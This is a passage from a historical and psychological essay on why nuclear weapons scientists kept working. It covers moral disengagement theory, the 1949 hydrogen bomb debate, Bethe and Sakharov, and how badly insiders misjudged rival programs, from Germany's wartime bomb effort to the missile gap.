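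McAlister's "Peace Test", the scale that most studies in this field use, has a related problem. People rate how far they would agree with using military force under each of 15 conditions. Those who accept force under many conditions would be more likely to support a particular war anyway, so a correlation between their scores and their support for the war is weak evidence that they have silenced their consciences.

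Reichert reviewed twelve articles, seven of which McAlister wrote or co-wrote. The studies that measured both disengagement and support for military force consistently found that people with higher disengagement scores supported force more. But most were surveys that did not control for other possible causes, so they could not show that disengagement produced the support. McAlister ran one randomized experiment, in which 73 American university students heard messages either encouraging or discouraging disengagement. The messages changed the students' attitudes to military force, at least for a short time. That shows people can be talked into or out of supporting a war, which could happen whether or not they had any guilt to suppress.

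Studies of professionals are a little more relevant to weapons scientists. Payne's *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2023) found that professional workers who scored higher on moral disengagement behaved unethically to benefit their employers more often. A 2023 conference paper with the same title found that, among 281 professional engineers, identifying strongly with an organization did not predict such behavior by itself. If the same is true in weapons laboratories, loyalty to the laboratory would not be enough to explain why people stay. But the workers in these studies were doing things that most people would agree are unethical, whereas many weapons scientists think their work is right.

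### Inside a weapons laboratory

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear protester, did fieldwork at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to learn what weapons scientists believed. The laboratory had designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile. Gusterson described his fieldwork in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). According to the book's publisher, the University of California Press, many of the scientists were Christians who were deeply convinced that their work was moral. MIT News reports that three-quarters were active Christians and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Some of the Christians suffered a good deal for their work in the 1980s, when local churches attacked the laboratory.

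One designer Gusterson described had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and finished his studies when physicists had few jobs to choose from. He reasoned that if he designed conventional weapons, they would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. This belief was convenient for someone who needed a job, but he had thought about who would die and chose between the two kinds of weapons on that basis. By Bandura's definitions, he was using moral justification, and perhaps advantageous comparison. We would also expect this reasoning from a man who was taking the moral question seriously.

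Other people who knew the laboratories reported much less moral reflection. The Los Alamos Study Group reproduces a passage in which Gusterson quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. King had the impression that most employees had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about whether the work was moral. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said that the ethics of their work was "never a topic of conversation". She accused them of relying on platitudes such as "we are the good guys".

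Both accounts can be true. Scientists who never discuss ethics at lunch may still give an anthropologist firm views, though they may have worked them out only when he asked. Livermore's rules also made it hard to discuss ethics outside the lab, with the people most likely to question a scientist's reasons. MIT Technology Review reports that scientists could not discuss their work even with their spouses, and that one wife learned what her husband's project was only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson.

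Gusterson also thought the laboratory helped create its scientists' beliefs. He wrote that it could "reshape the identities and imaginations of its employees" as they became weapons scientists. Nuclear tests were part of this, because each difficult test that succeeded strengthened the scientists' shared belief that competent people could keep nuclear weapons under control. They extended that confidence from the device to deterrence. Although a successful test is good evidence that a bomb works, it doesn't show how a frightened government will behave in a crisis.

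### The language of nuclear strategy

Carol Cohn made a similar discovery among the strategists who planned how governments might use nuclear weapons. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes two weeks she spent at a summer program, listening to men calmly discuss nuclear war. She was "aghast, but morbidly fascinated", and wanted to know how they could think that way. She stayed on when a university center on defense technology and arms control offered her the chance.

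Cohn concluded that strategists' specialized language, which she called "technostrategic", did much to quiet their moral doubt. For example, they spoke of "clean bombs", meaning weapons that release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. Such euphemisms are an example of Bandura's second mechanism, here shared by a whole profession. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, describes Cohn as arguing that they let strategists put off thinking about the deaths their plans would cause.

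Cohn learned the strategists' language so that she could argue with them, and found that the better she spoke it, the harder it became to express her own concerns. Since it had this effect on a critic of nuclear weapons, the vocabulary may keep moral questions out of a discussion even when nobody is trying to avoid guilt. Bandura describes a different process, in which people protect their self-respect. However, Cohn's account rests on one person's observations, and technical terms have legitimate uses. Los Alamos used the code word "gadget" for secrecy, although it sounds like a euphemism.

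### Does the theory assume that they were wrong?

The Livermore designers who said that nuclear deterrence prevented a third world war may have been right, in which case they had no guilt to suppress. But if deterrence was a reckless gamble that happened to succeed, their claim might have been an excuse. Psychologists cannot settle this by studying the designers, because the answer depends on history and ethics.

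Dahl and Waltzer make this objection to Bandura's whole approach. They write that his 2016 book, *Moral Disengagement*, never explicitly defines moral disengagement. He uses the term when someone has violated a principle and does not feel as bad about it as they should, and Bandura himself usually decides how bad that is. For instance, he says that jurors in death penalty cases displace responsibility when they regard themselves as following the court's instructions, but this is true only if jurors ought to see their role differently.

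Dahl and Waltzer think most people whom Bandura calls disengaged are choosing between conflicting principles. One of Bandura's cases is Alvin York, an American soldier who won the Medal of Honor in the First World War. York began as a conscientious objector and came to believe that God sometimes permits fighting in war. Bandura treats this as moral justification. Dahl and Waltzer reply that York may have changed his mind about what was right. They add that he later criticized America's part in the war, which is odd if he had switched off his conscience.

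Rotblat is an even better case for them. His long search for a justification looks like textbook moral disengagement. Yet he asked to leave once the justification no longer applied, so his willingness to do the work had depended on it. Bandura's list would describe him and a colleague equally well, even if the colleague had given the same reason in 1939 and kept working until Hiroshima without reconsidering it.

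Bandura has a partial answer. His theory concerns people who violate their own standards, so a researcher would have to establish a scientist's standards but not judge whether nuclear weapons are wrong. In his published reply to Dahl and Waltzer, he adds that studies of moral reasoning rarely measure what people do, and so cannot explain why they act against their principles. This criticism is fair, as Dahl and Waltzer's interviews with college students about cheating show. Nearly all the students said cheating was generally wrong, and all could remember doing something of the kind, but about half said they had not thought they were doing anything wrong at the time. Dahl and Waltzer take this as evidence that the students were confused about the rules, but students who had successfully disengaged would also say they had seen nothing wrong in what they did.

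Weapons scientists' own statements are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Dahl and Waltzer note that people defending themselves in public seldom admit to doubts, so their confidence does not prove they have none. This may apply to Gusterson's designers, who knew that many outsiders thought their work was evil. Late recollections such as Feynman's and Olum's may instead overstate the doubts.

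### How could researchers test it?

To test the theory on weapons scientists, researchers would first have to ask them what they thought about weapons of mass destruction before they joined a program. Building warheads would not violate the standards of a physicist who already believed in deterrence, but the theory predicts that a physicist who thought such weapons were always wrong would make more and more excuses as the work went on. Researchers would also need to follow recruits for several years and compare them with similar physicists in civilian jobs. Otherwise they could not tell whether weapons work changes people's views or attracts people who already approve of it.

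Researchers could also apply the test for rationalization by checking whether scientists' conduct changes when the threat from the rival does. The theory predicts that someone who relies on the rival argument to avoid guilt will be reluctant to examine intelligence about the rival, while someone who sincerely believes the argument will want to see it. Researchers can check this without deciding whether the weapon is justified.

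Existing questionnaires measure none of this. The children's version covers teasing and fighting, the Peace Test covers support for war, and Payne's research covers misconduct on an employer's behalf. The psychologist Celia Moore and her colleagues complained that researchers kept inventing new measures for each study, often without developing them systematically. A measure for weapons scientists would have to record what they believe about the rival, how they reached that belief and what would change their minds.

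It could also ask them to judge the other side. Bandura notes that adversaries justify their own violence and condemn the same conduct in their enemies. An American designer who thinks fear of the Soviet Union excuses his work could say whether fear of the United States excuses a Soviet designer's work. He might have a good reason to say no, as a physicist comparing America with Nazi Germany would have had in 1942. But he would have to give that reason rather than rely on "if we don't, they will," which the Soviet designer could say too.

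## Was it the rival or the technical problem that held them?

Rotblat thought curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying at Los Alamos. A scientist absorbed in a problem and a scientist afraid of a rival will both keep working while the problem and the rival remain, so we can tell them apart only in cases where one changed and the other did not. The history of the hydrogen bomb provides some. The Soviet threat grew suddenly when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but American scientists had no good design for a hydrogen bomb until 1951.

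Oppenheimer gave his own answer on 2 November 1945, in a speech to the scientists at Los Alamos just after he resigned as director. Los Alamos has since published it as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He listed the reasons people had given for joining. They had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first, though this "wore off a little" once victory was certain. Some were curious or wanted adventure. Others thought the world should know what was possible while it still felt the horror of war, or that the United States was the safest place to develop such a weapon. Oppenheimer said he had probably used all these arguments himself, but that the real reason was "an organic necessity", because a scientist "cannot stop such a thing" and believes it is good to find out how the world works.

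He was speaking to people who had just built the bomb, and calling the work a necessity meant they didn't have to defend it. He also admitted that the bomb involved no revolutionary ideas and that he did not feel they had learned much from it "in a deep sense", which does not suggest that they built it to find out how the world works. Four years later, he and seven other scientists advised the government not to develop a weapon they thought they could probably build.

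### The advice of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A fission bomb supplies the heat and pressure to start the fusion. Deuterium is cheap, and designers can keep adding more, so the explosion has no upper limit on its size in principle. Physicists called the idea the Super.

Teller had wanted to build the Super since the early 1940s, before the Soviets had a bomb of any kind. Their first atomic test gave him and other supporters a new argument, which the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, summarized in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They held that the Soviets were bound to build the Super eventually, so giving it up would at best make America a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

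On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, a fellow government adviser, that the Super was technically much as it had been seven years earlier, but that opinion about it had changed. Ernest Lawrence, he wrote, had convinced himself that the Soviets would soon build one and that America "had better beat them to it". Oppenheimer doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". He worried that people would see it as the way to save the country, but he also thought it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) prints the letter with the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing.

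Glenn Seaborg, who had been on the Franck committee, wrote to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super, but would have to hear "some good arguments" before he had the courage to recommend against it.

Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee (1949), which gave the Atomic Energy Commission scientific advice. The committee met on 29 and 30 October without Seaborg. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it only on military targets. None of them would endorse a high-priority program to build it.

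Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the Super might become a weapon of genocide and "should never be produced". They replied to the argument that the Soviets might build one by saying that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them." They added that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

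Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing methods would very probably detect another country's preparations once it reached the testing stage. They too relied on atomic bombs for retaliation.

Both groups therefore accepted that the Soviets might go ahead, but denied that a Soviet lead would be disastrous. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended stepping up work on battlefield atomic weapons and studying how to produce more fissionable material.

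### A decision, then a design

In a report reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that it could not settle the question by itself. Most of the commissioners agreed with the committee. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. York writes that Truman relied on his own political judgment and on all the advice he had received.

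Nobody yet knew how to build the hydrogen bomb. The main plan was to ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium with a fission bomb and hope that the burning would travel to the other end. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) reported that scientists there still could not say whether any such weapon was feasible or worth the money.

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different arrangement, now called the Teller-Ulam design, in which X-rays from a fission bomb compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. This lets a small fission explosion ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. Hans Bethe later called the idea "a stroke of genius". The United States tested it on 1 November 1952, and the explosion was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb.

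### "Technically sweet"

In April 1954 the government held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. One charge was that he had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer replied that the committee would probably have written a different report if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, adding that you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He thought the same had been true of the atomic bomb. Three days later he said that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and that the only question left was what to do with the weapon once they had it.

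Oppenheimer made these remarks while defending himself against a charge of obstruction, and it helped him to say that his objections had depended on a poor design. That makes the remarks less reliable as an admission that physicists will build anything sufficiently clever. Elsewhere in his testimony, he insisted that the objection behind the committee's advice was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

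He came closest to reconciling these statements when he called the 1949 program "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense. He said one could therefore argue "also" that one did not want the weapon even if one could have it. If this is right, the poor design made an existing moral objection easier to raise.

Oppenheimer also testified that the committee never mentioned the moral and political issues again in its advice on the hydrogen bomb. If he remembered correctly, its members had stopped raising them officially well before Teller and Ulam found their design. Truman's decision explains that silence better than the elegance of the physics does, though the new design can explain why work that had seemed hopeless became attractive.

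### Why Bethe refused and then returned

Bethe told the same hearing that he was unhappy to admit how little attention he had paid to the morality of the atomic bomb during the war, but he thought much more carefully about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come to Los Alamos full time. Teller's ideas impressed him, but an even bigger bomb seemed "a very terrible undertaking", and he talked it over at length with his wife. He consulted Oppenheimer, who was equally undecided, and then talked for a long time with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if America won, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve. Bethe phoned Teller and turned down his request.

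He wanted the United States to try once more for an agreement with the Soviets, limiting the talks to six months or a year. He thought the country could safely give them that much of a head start because it had so many atomic bombs. He also hoped it would be easier to give up a weapon that did not exist yet.

After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Hans Bethe offered to work on the hydrogen bomb. He testified that he mainly hoped to prove it impossible, because America would be safest if nobody could build one. After the Teller-Ulam design ended that hope, he concluded that if such weapons were possible, the United States should have them "first and as soon as possible". He spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to prepare the first test.

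Bethe thus kept working on the bomb while his reason for doing so changed to its opposite, which is usually a sign of rationalization. But both reasons came from the same fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he had changed his conduct before when circumstances changed. He also never claimed to have settled the matter, and in 1954 he still thought he might have done "the wrong thing".

His case shows why the effect of the 1951 design is hard to interpret. The design made the problem more interesting, but it also showed that the Soviets could build the weapon too, so even a scientist with no interest in the physics might have changed sides. In the earlier example with invented losses, building was the better choice if the probability that the rival would go ahead was above 0.37. Now suppose that a crash program adds a loss of 10, whether or not the weapon is possible. The threshold is then 0.57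 if there is an even chance that the weapon is possible, and 0.47 if it is certainly possible. Someone who thinks the rival has a 50 percent chance of building any weapon that is possible should therefore oppose the program before the discovery and support it afterwards.

### Sakharov's side of the race

Andrei Sakharov, whose design became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he did not want to leave fundamental physics or his mentor, Igor Tamm. He refused even though the United States, an obvious rival for a Soviet physicist to fear, was then the only country with atomic bombs.

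In June 1948 the authorities assigned Tamm and Sakharov to study the hydrogen bomb. This time "nobody bothered to ask my consent", Sakharov recalled (sakharov.space, *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*). By August he had invented the "layer cake", in which shells of fusion fuel and uranium surround an atomic bomb.

He soon had both motives. In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that he had "no doubts about the vital importance" of a Soviet superweapon for his country and the balance of power. He also found the work absorbing, and in his memoirs he called the physics of nuclear explosions a theoretician's paradise.

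Sakharov later suspected that the work had shaped some of his beliefs. When Stalin died in 1953, he wrote to his wife about the dead man's humanity, although he knew of the arrests and the torture. He explained in his memoirs that he had put so much of himself into the cause that he needed "to create an illusory world, to justify myself". Yet he never gave up his belief in parity. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* describes him as convinced all his life that his weapons work had been necessary, for the world as well as for his country. He held this view even as a famous dissident, when he had no reason to flatter the Soviet state. *Patriotic Work*, a review in the London Review of Books, found no sign that he had ever asked whether it was wise to give such weapons to Khrushchev and Brezhnev.

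He also thought the American committee had been naive about Stalin. According to the abstract of *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), he dismissed Fermi and Rabi's hope for an agreement. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and kept building.

The dates partly support Sakharov. Goncharov recounts in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using fission bombs to start fusion in a memo of September 1945. Tamm's group was at work 19 months before Truman's announcement. In 1949 Oppenheimer had assumed that the Soviets would mostly imitate the Americans and would have less reason to build a hydrogen bomb if America did not. He was partly right, since spies had passed American ideas to the Soviets, but by 1954 he thought America probably could not have stopped them. Still, Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had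 no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view of how Stalin would have answered an American offer is an informed guess.

### Could the United States have waited?

York's argument does not require Stalin to show restraint. He imagines that the United States follows the committee's advice, giving up the Super but improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviets ignore the example. In August 1953 they test the layer cake, as they really did, at about 400 kilotons. The United States already has a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which it really tested in November 1952 and which Bethe had originally proposed as a substitute for the Super. The Soviet test then sets off an American crash program, with better computers and more experimental results than scientists had in 1950.

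York estimated when each side would have tested a true superbomb, meaning one that uses a small fission explosion to set off a very large fusion explosion:

| Scenario | First American test | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

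In the worst case, the Soviets would have been a few months ahead. York thought this lead would not have mattered, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and America could produce them faster. At best, both countries might have delayed the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, could agree to limit it. York gave this much less than an even chance, but thought it was worth a small risk.

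The race also looked closer at the time than it was. The Soviets needed three years to match the American test of 1952. The gap shrinks to about nine months only if the layer cake is counted as a hydrogen bomb, and it was a different kind of device.

York wrote with hindsight. His most probable scenario also assumes that the Soviets needed the American test to show them that a better design existed, and perhaps needed clues from its fallout. How they reached the Teller-Ulam idea remains uncertain. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes Sakharov's account as ambiguous and "really puzzling". But York's worst case allows for the Soviets finding the idea on schedule without an American test to learn from. So the advocates were right that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb, but probably wrong that waiting would have been disastrous.

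### Comparing the episodes

| Case | The rival | The technical work | What the scientists did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | Germany defeated | Urgent and unfinished | Worked faster |
| Met Lab, 1945 | Germany defeated | Mostly finished | Organized dissent |
| Sakharov, 1946–47 | America alone had the bomb | Other physics attracted him more | Refused to join |
| Advisory committee, 1949 | Soviets had just tested a bomb | Poor design | Opposed the Super |
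| American doubters, 1951 | Soviet threat continued | Excellent design | Dropped or softened their opposition |

Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory make the best comparison because the German threat ended for both at the same moment in 1945. Oppenheimer testified that work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany's surrender because "we were still more frantic to have the job done". In Chicago, where the main work was over, scientists wrote the Franck Report and signed Szilard's petition. This is consistent with the idea that an unfinished technical problem keeps people from asking questions.

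But the laboratories differed in other ways. Oppenheimer discouraged petitions at Los Alamos, while senior scientists in Chicago wrote them. The Chicago scientists also had more free time, and we cannot separate the effect of having time to think from that of losing interest in the work. At Los Alamos, the war with Japan gave people a reason to hurry that had nothing to do with curiosity.

Los Alamos carried on after Germany's defeat in 1945, so its scientists did not need the original rival to keep working. A rival was not sufficient either, since the advisory committee opposed the Super in 1949, just after the Soviet threat had grown. But the committee members were advising on a program, not deciding whether to abandon their own half-finished work. We cannot infer from their opposition what they would have done if they had been building the Super when the Soviets tested their bomb.

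The evidence from 1951 that the technical problem held them is weaker than Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" suggests. Truman made his decision and the Korean War began after the committee gave its advice but before the new design existed. Bethe went back to weapons work because of Korea, months before there was an appealing design to attract him.

Most of what we know about these motives also comes from later accounts. Bethe and Oppenheimer testified three to five years after the events, at a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty. Sakharov wrote his memoirs decades afterwards. Documents from the time do not depend on memory, but they do not always agree either. Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the Super, and nine days later he signed a statement that nobody should ever produce one. When a lawyer at the hearing asked whether the statement opposed only a crash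 program, Oppenheimer conceded that "it opposed the program", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. That makes it less likely that he meant America should study the weapon without building it.

Oppenheimer also told the hearing that the world would be somewhat safer if both countries could have avoided developing the hydrogen bomb. Someone who believes that should be willing to give up even a brilliant design if the rival verifiably gives up its own, while someone who builds whatever is technically sweet would go ahead anyway. Oppenheimer never had to make that choice because the Soviets did not stop.

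## How accurate were insiders' beliefs about rival programs?

The Americans who expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb were right, but people inside secret programs have often been badly wrong about their rivals. In three of the five cases below they exaggerated the threat, and in the other two they underestimated it.

| Case | What insiders believed | What was true | When it was knowable | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
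| German atomic bomb, 1941–44 | Germany was probably ahead | Germany had only a small research project | Strong hints from 1941, near proof in December 1944 | A few physicists in Britain, later Groves and a few officials |
| Allied atomic bomb, seen from Germany | Germany was far ahead | The Allies were years ahead | August 1945 | Nobody in the German project before Hiroshima |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | 1953 at the earliest | First test in August 1949 | Roughly, from 1945 | Nobody for certain, though the Franck committee came close |
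| "Bomber gap", mid-1950s | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | About 30 of the main type in 1956 | From 1956, when American spy planes photographed Soviet bases | Officials cleared to see the photographs |
| "Missile gap", 1957–61 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by about 1961 | A handful | September 1961 | People cleared to see the new estimate |

### What Germany was doing

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb at first. Germans had discovered fission and, according to HistoryNet, began uranium research two years before the Americans. *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence by Houghton (2013), describes how Germany captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide in Belgium in 1940. Germany was also trying to produce more heavy water, which a reactor can use to slow neutrons, at a plant in occupied Norway.

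But the German army lost interest in the winter of 1941–42. As the war in Russia went badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the fighting, and the army handed the uranium project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the munitions minister, Albert Speer, concluded that pursuing a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the cost of the rocket at 2 billion marks and the wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb program.

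Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build a bomb. Popp and colleagues stress that no German worked out how a bomb would explode, something the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done in Britain within a few days in 1940. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, thinks the Germans understood more than that. In 1942 their army estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was about right. He thinks they decided a bomb was not worth the risk and expense, and he finds the American decision to build one stranger than the German decision not to.

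### Evidence in the open

German physicists kept publishing throughout the war. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls studied the journals in the early years of the war and saw no sign of a crash program. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring," he wrote. He and Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy, reviewed the literature again in August 1942 and were not greatly alarmed. Soviet scientists reached a similar conclusion because Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays.

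American intelligence officers thought the same kind of paper was a trick. Houghton explains that they saw articles on subjects that American censors would have banned, and decided that Germany wanted the Allies to think it had given up. They also worried when they found little news about uranium, because news of Germany's rockets had leaked out and they took the difference as a sign of tighter secrecy.

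These two inferences are inconsistent. If silence raises the probability of a secret program, publication must lower it, even if the possibility of a trick makes the drop smaller. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Germany has a bomb program. He thinks Germany would be 90 percent likely to publish a revealing paper if it had no program, and 30 percent likely if it had one and wanted to deceive people. When the paper appears, his estimate should fall from 50 percent to 25 percent.

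Other information was out of date. Niels Bohr met Heisenberg in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 and left believing that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. He probably told American intelligence this when he reached the United States in December 1943. By then the German army had been out of the project for almost two years.

Some writers claim that the British knew the truth in 1942. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) says that a Norwegian source reported heavy water going to only two addresses, in Berlin and Leipzig, which suggested experiments rather than a factory, and that the British did not share this. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract, discusses a claim that the British spy Paul Rosbaud reported that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb, but calls the evidence "thinly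 documented". In Houghton's more cautious account, British intelligence knew about the German scientists and the raw materials, found nothing connecting them to a large industrial effort, and kept looking until the end of the war. British officials seem to have been fairly confident by October 1944, when Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

### The papers at Strasbourg

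The Americans got their own proof a few weeks later. Groves had sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies and find out what the Germans had done. The mission reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found several German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They would not talk, but they had left behind thousands of documents, including ordinary letters between colleagues.

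Samuel Goudsmit, the Alsos mission's chief scientist, arrived on 3 December 1944 and read the captured German papers. The papers showed that by August the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor and had separated no useful amount of uranium-235. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

Vannevar Bush passed the news to General Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith. Smith asked whether Eisenhower should attack sooner, even if that meant more casualties, to end the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush told him there was no need. So the discovery did affect plans for the ground war, while work at Los Alamos sped up.

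Groves remained cautious. That December an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to kill him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg did not shoot him. In March 1945 Groves wrote only that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that the Germans "are now behind us".

Few of the people building the bomb heard any of this. Goudsmit, the scientist who knew most about the German program, could not compare it with the American one because he knew nothing about the American project's progress. Groves's staff had liked him for the job partly for that reason, since he could not reveal that progress if the Germans caught him.

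### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British locked up ten German scientists in Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them for six months. The scientists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. *Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, prints their reactions to the news of Hiroshima on 6 August. Otto Hahn told Heisenberg, "you're just second-raters and you might as well pack up." Heisenberg said, "I still don't believe a word about the bomb," and suggested that somebody in America was bluffing.

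That night Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had never believed anyone could get it pure. He then tried to work it out. If each fission releases two neutrons, it takes about 80 doublings to split the roughly 10²⁴ nuclei in a kilogram. He assumed that a neutron travels 6 centimeters in a random direction between fissions. After 80 steps it would be about 6 × √80, or 54, centimeters from where it started. He took that as the radius of the bomb and put the weight at about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, and that the method is also wrong. Oak Ridge supplied only about 70 kilograms for the Hiroshima bomb. Heisenberg outlined a better calculation to his colleagues a week later.

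Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) warns that the British transcribed only what interested them and that mostly English translations survive. People have used the transcripts to argue both that the German scientists wanted a bomb and that they held back on principle. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win, but another prisoner, Erich Bagge, called it "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed. Still, the prisoners' surprise at the news of Hiroshima is hard to dismiss, since they did not know they were being recorded.

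Wellerstein thinks the Germans did so little partly because they did not fear an Allied bomb. If so, American secrecy helped prevent a race. A Manhattan Project scientist who had revealed the American program in 1942, hoping to stop it, might have given German scientists the argument they lacked. By 1944 this danger was much smaller, because Germany no longer had time to build a bomb.

### The missile gap

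In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", a period when the Soviets would have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, to help prevent such an attack. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalls working seventy-hour weeks in the summer of 1958. He and another young analyst turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect from it.

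The secret forecasts he read predicted several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly by 1959. Later forecasts were lower but still alarming. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had predicted in 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961. The Air Force had predicted 200, and the Army and Navy 50.

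In September 1961 new intelligence forced the agencies to revise their estimate. Ellsberg remembered the new figure as exactly four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. But the estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for only a few launchers at the test range and one other site, so Ellsberg's four may have been close to the real number, but the agencies were not certain of it.

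They thought that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

Ellsberg concluded that he had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as the number of Soviet missiles. If the Soviets had wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, they would have built missiles as fast as possible in those years, and they had not. That undermined his belief that they were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem". The United States still went on building its own missiles, so the supposed missile gap cannot have been the only reason for them.

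The Soviets still posed a threat. According to the same estimate, they had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and their leaders still wanted several hundred ICBMs. A later State Department document, *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the ICBM force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The forecasters had been wrong about how soon the missiles would come, which was what mattered to anyone deciding in 1958 whether to rush.

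### Why the estimates were wrong

Intelligence officers tend to plan for the worst because missing a real threat is usually worse than preparing for an imaginary one. Groves's staff feared that the Germans would find an easier way to make a bomb, and Oppenheimer warned them that a German might separate uranium "in his kitchen sink". The staff were trying to avoid mirror-imaging, the intelligence analysts' term for assuming that an enemy will do things the way you do. But because they took small-scale separation seriously, the absence of large factories could not reassure them.

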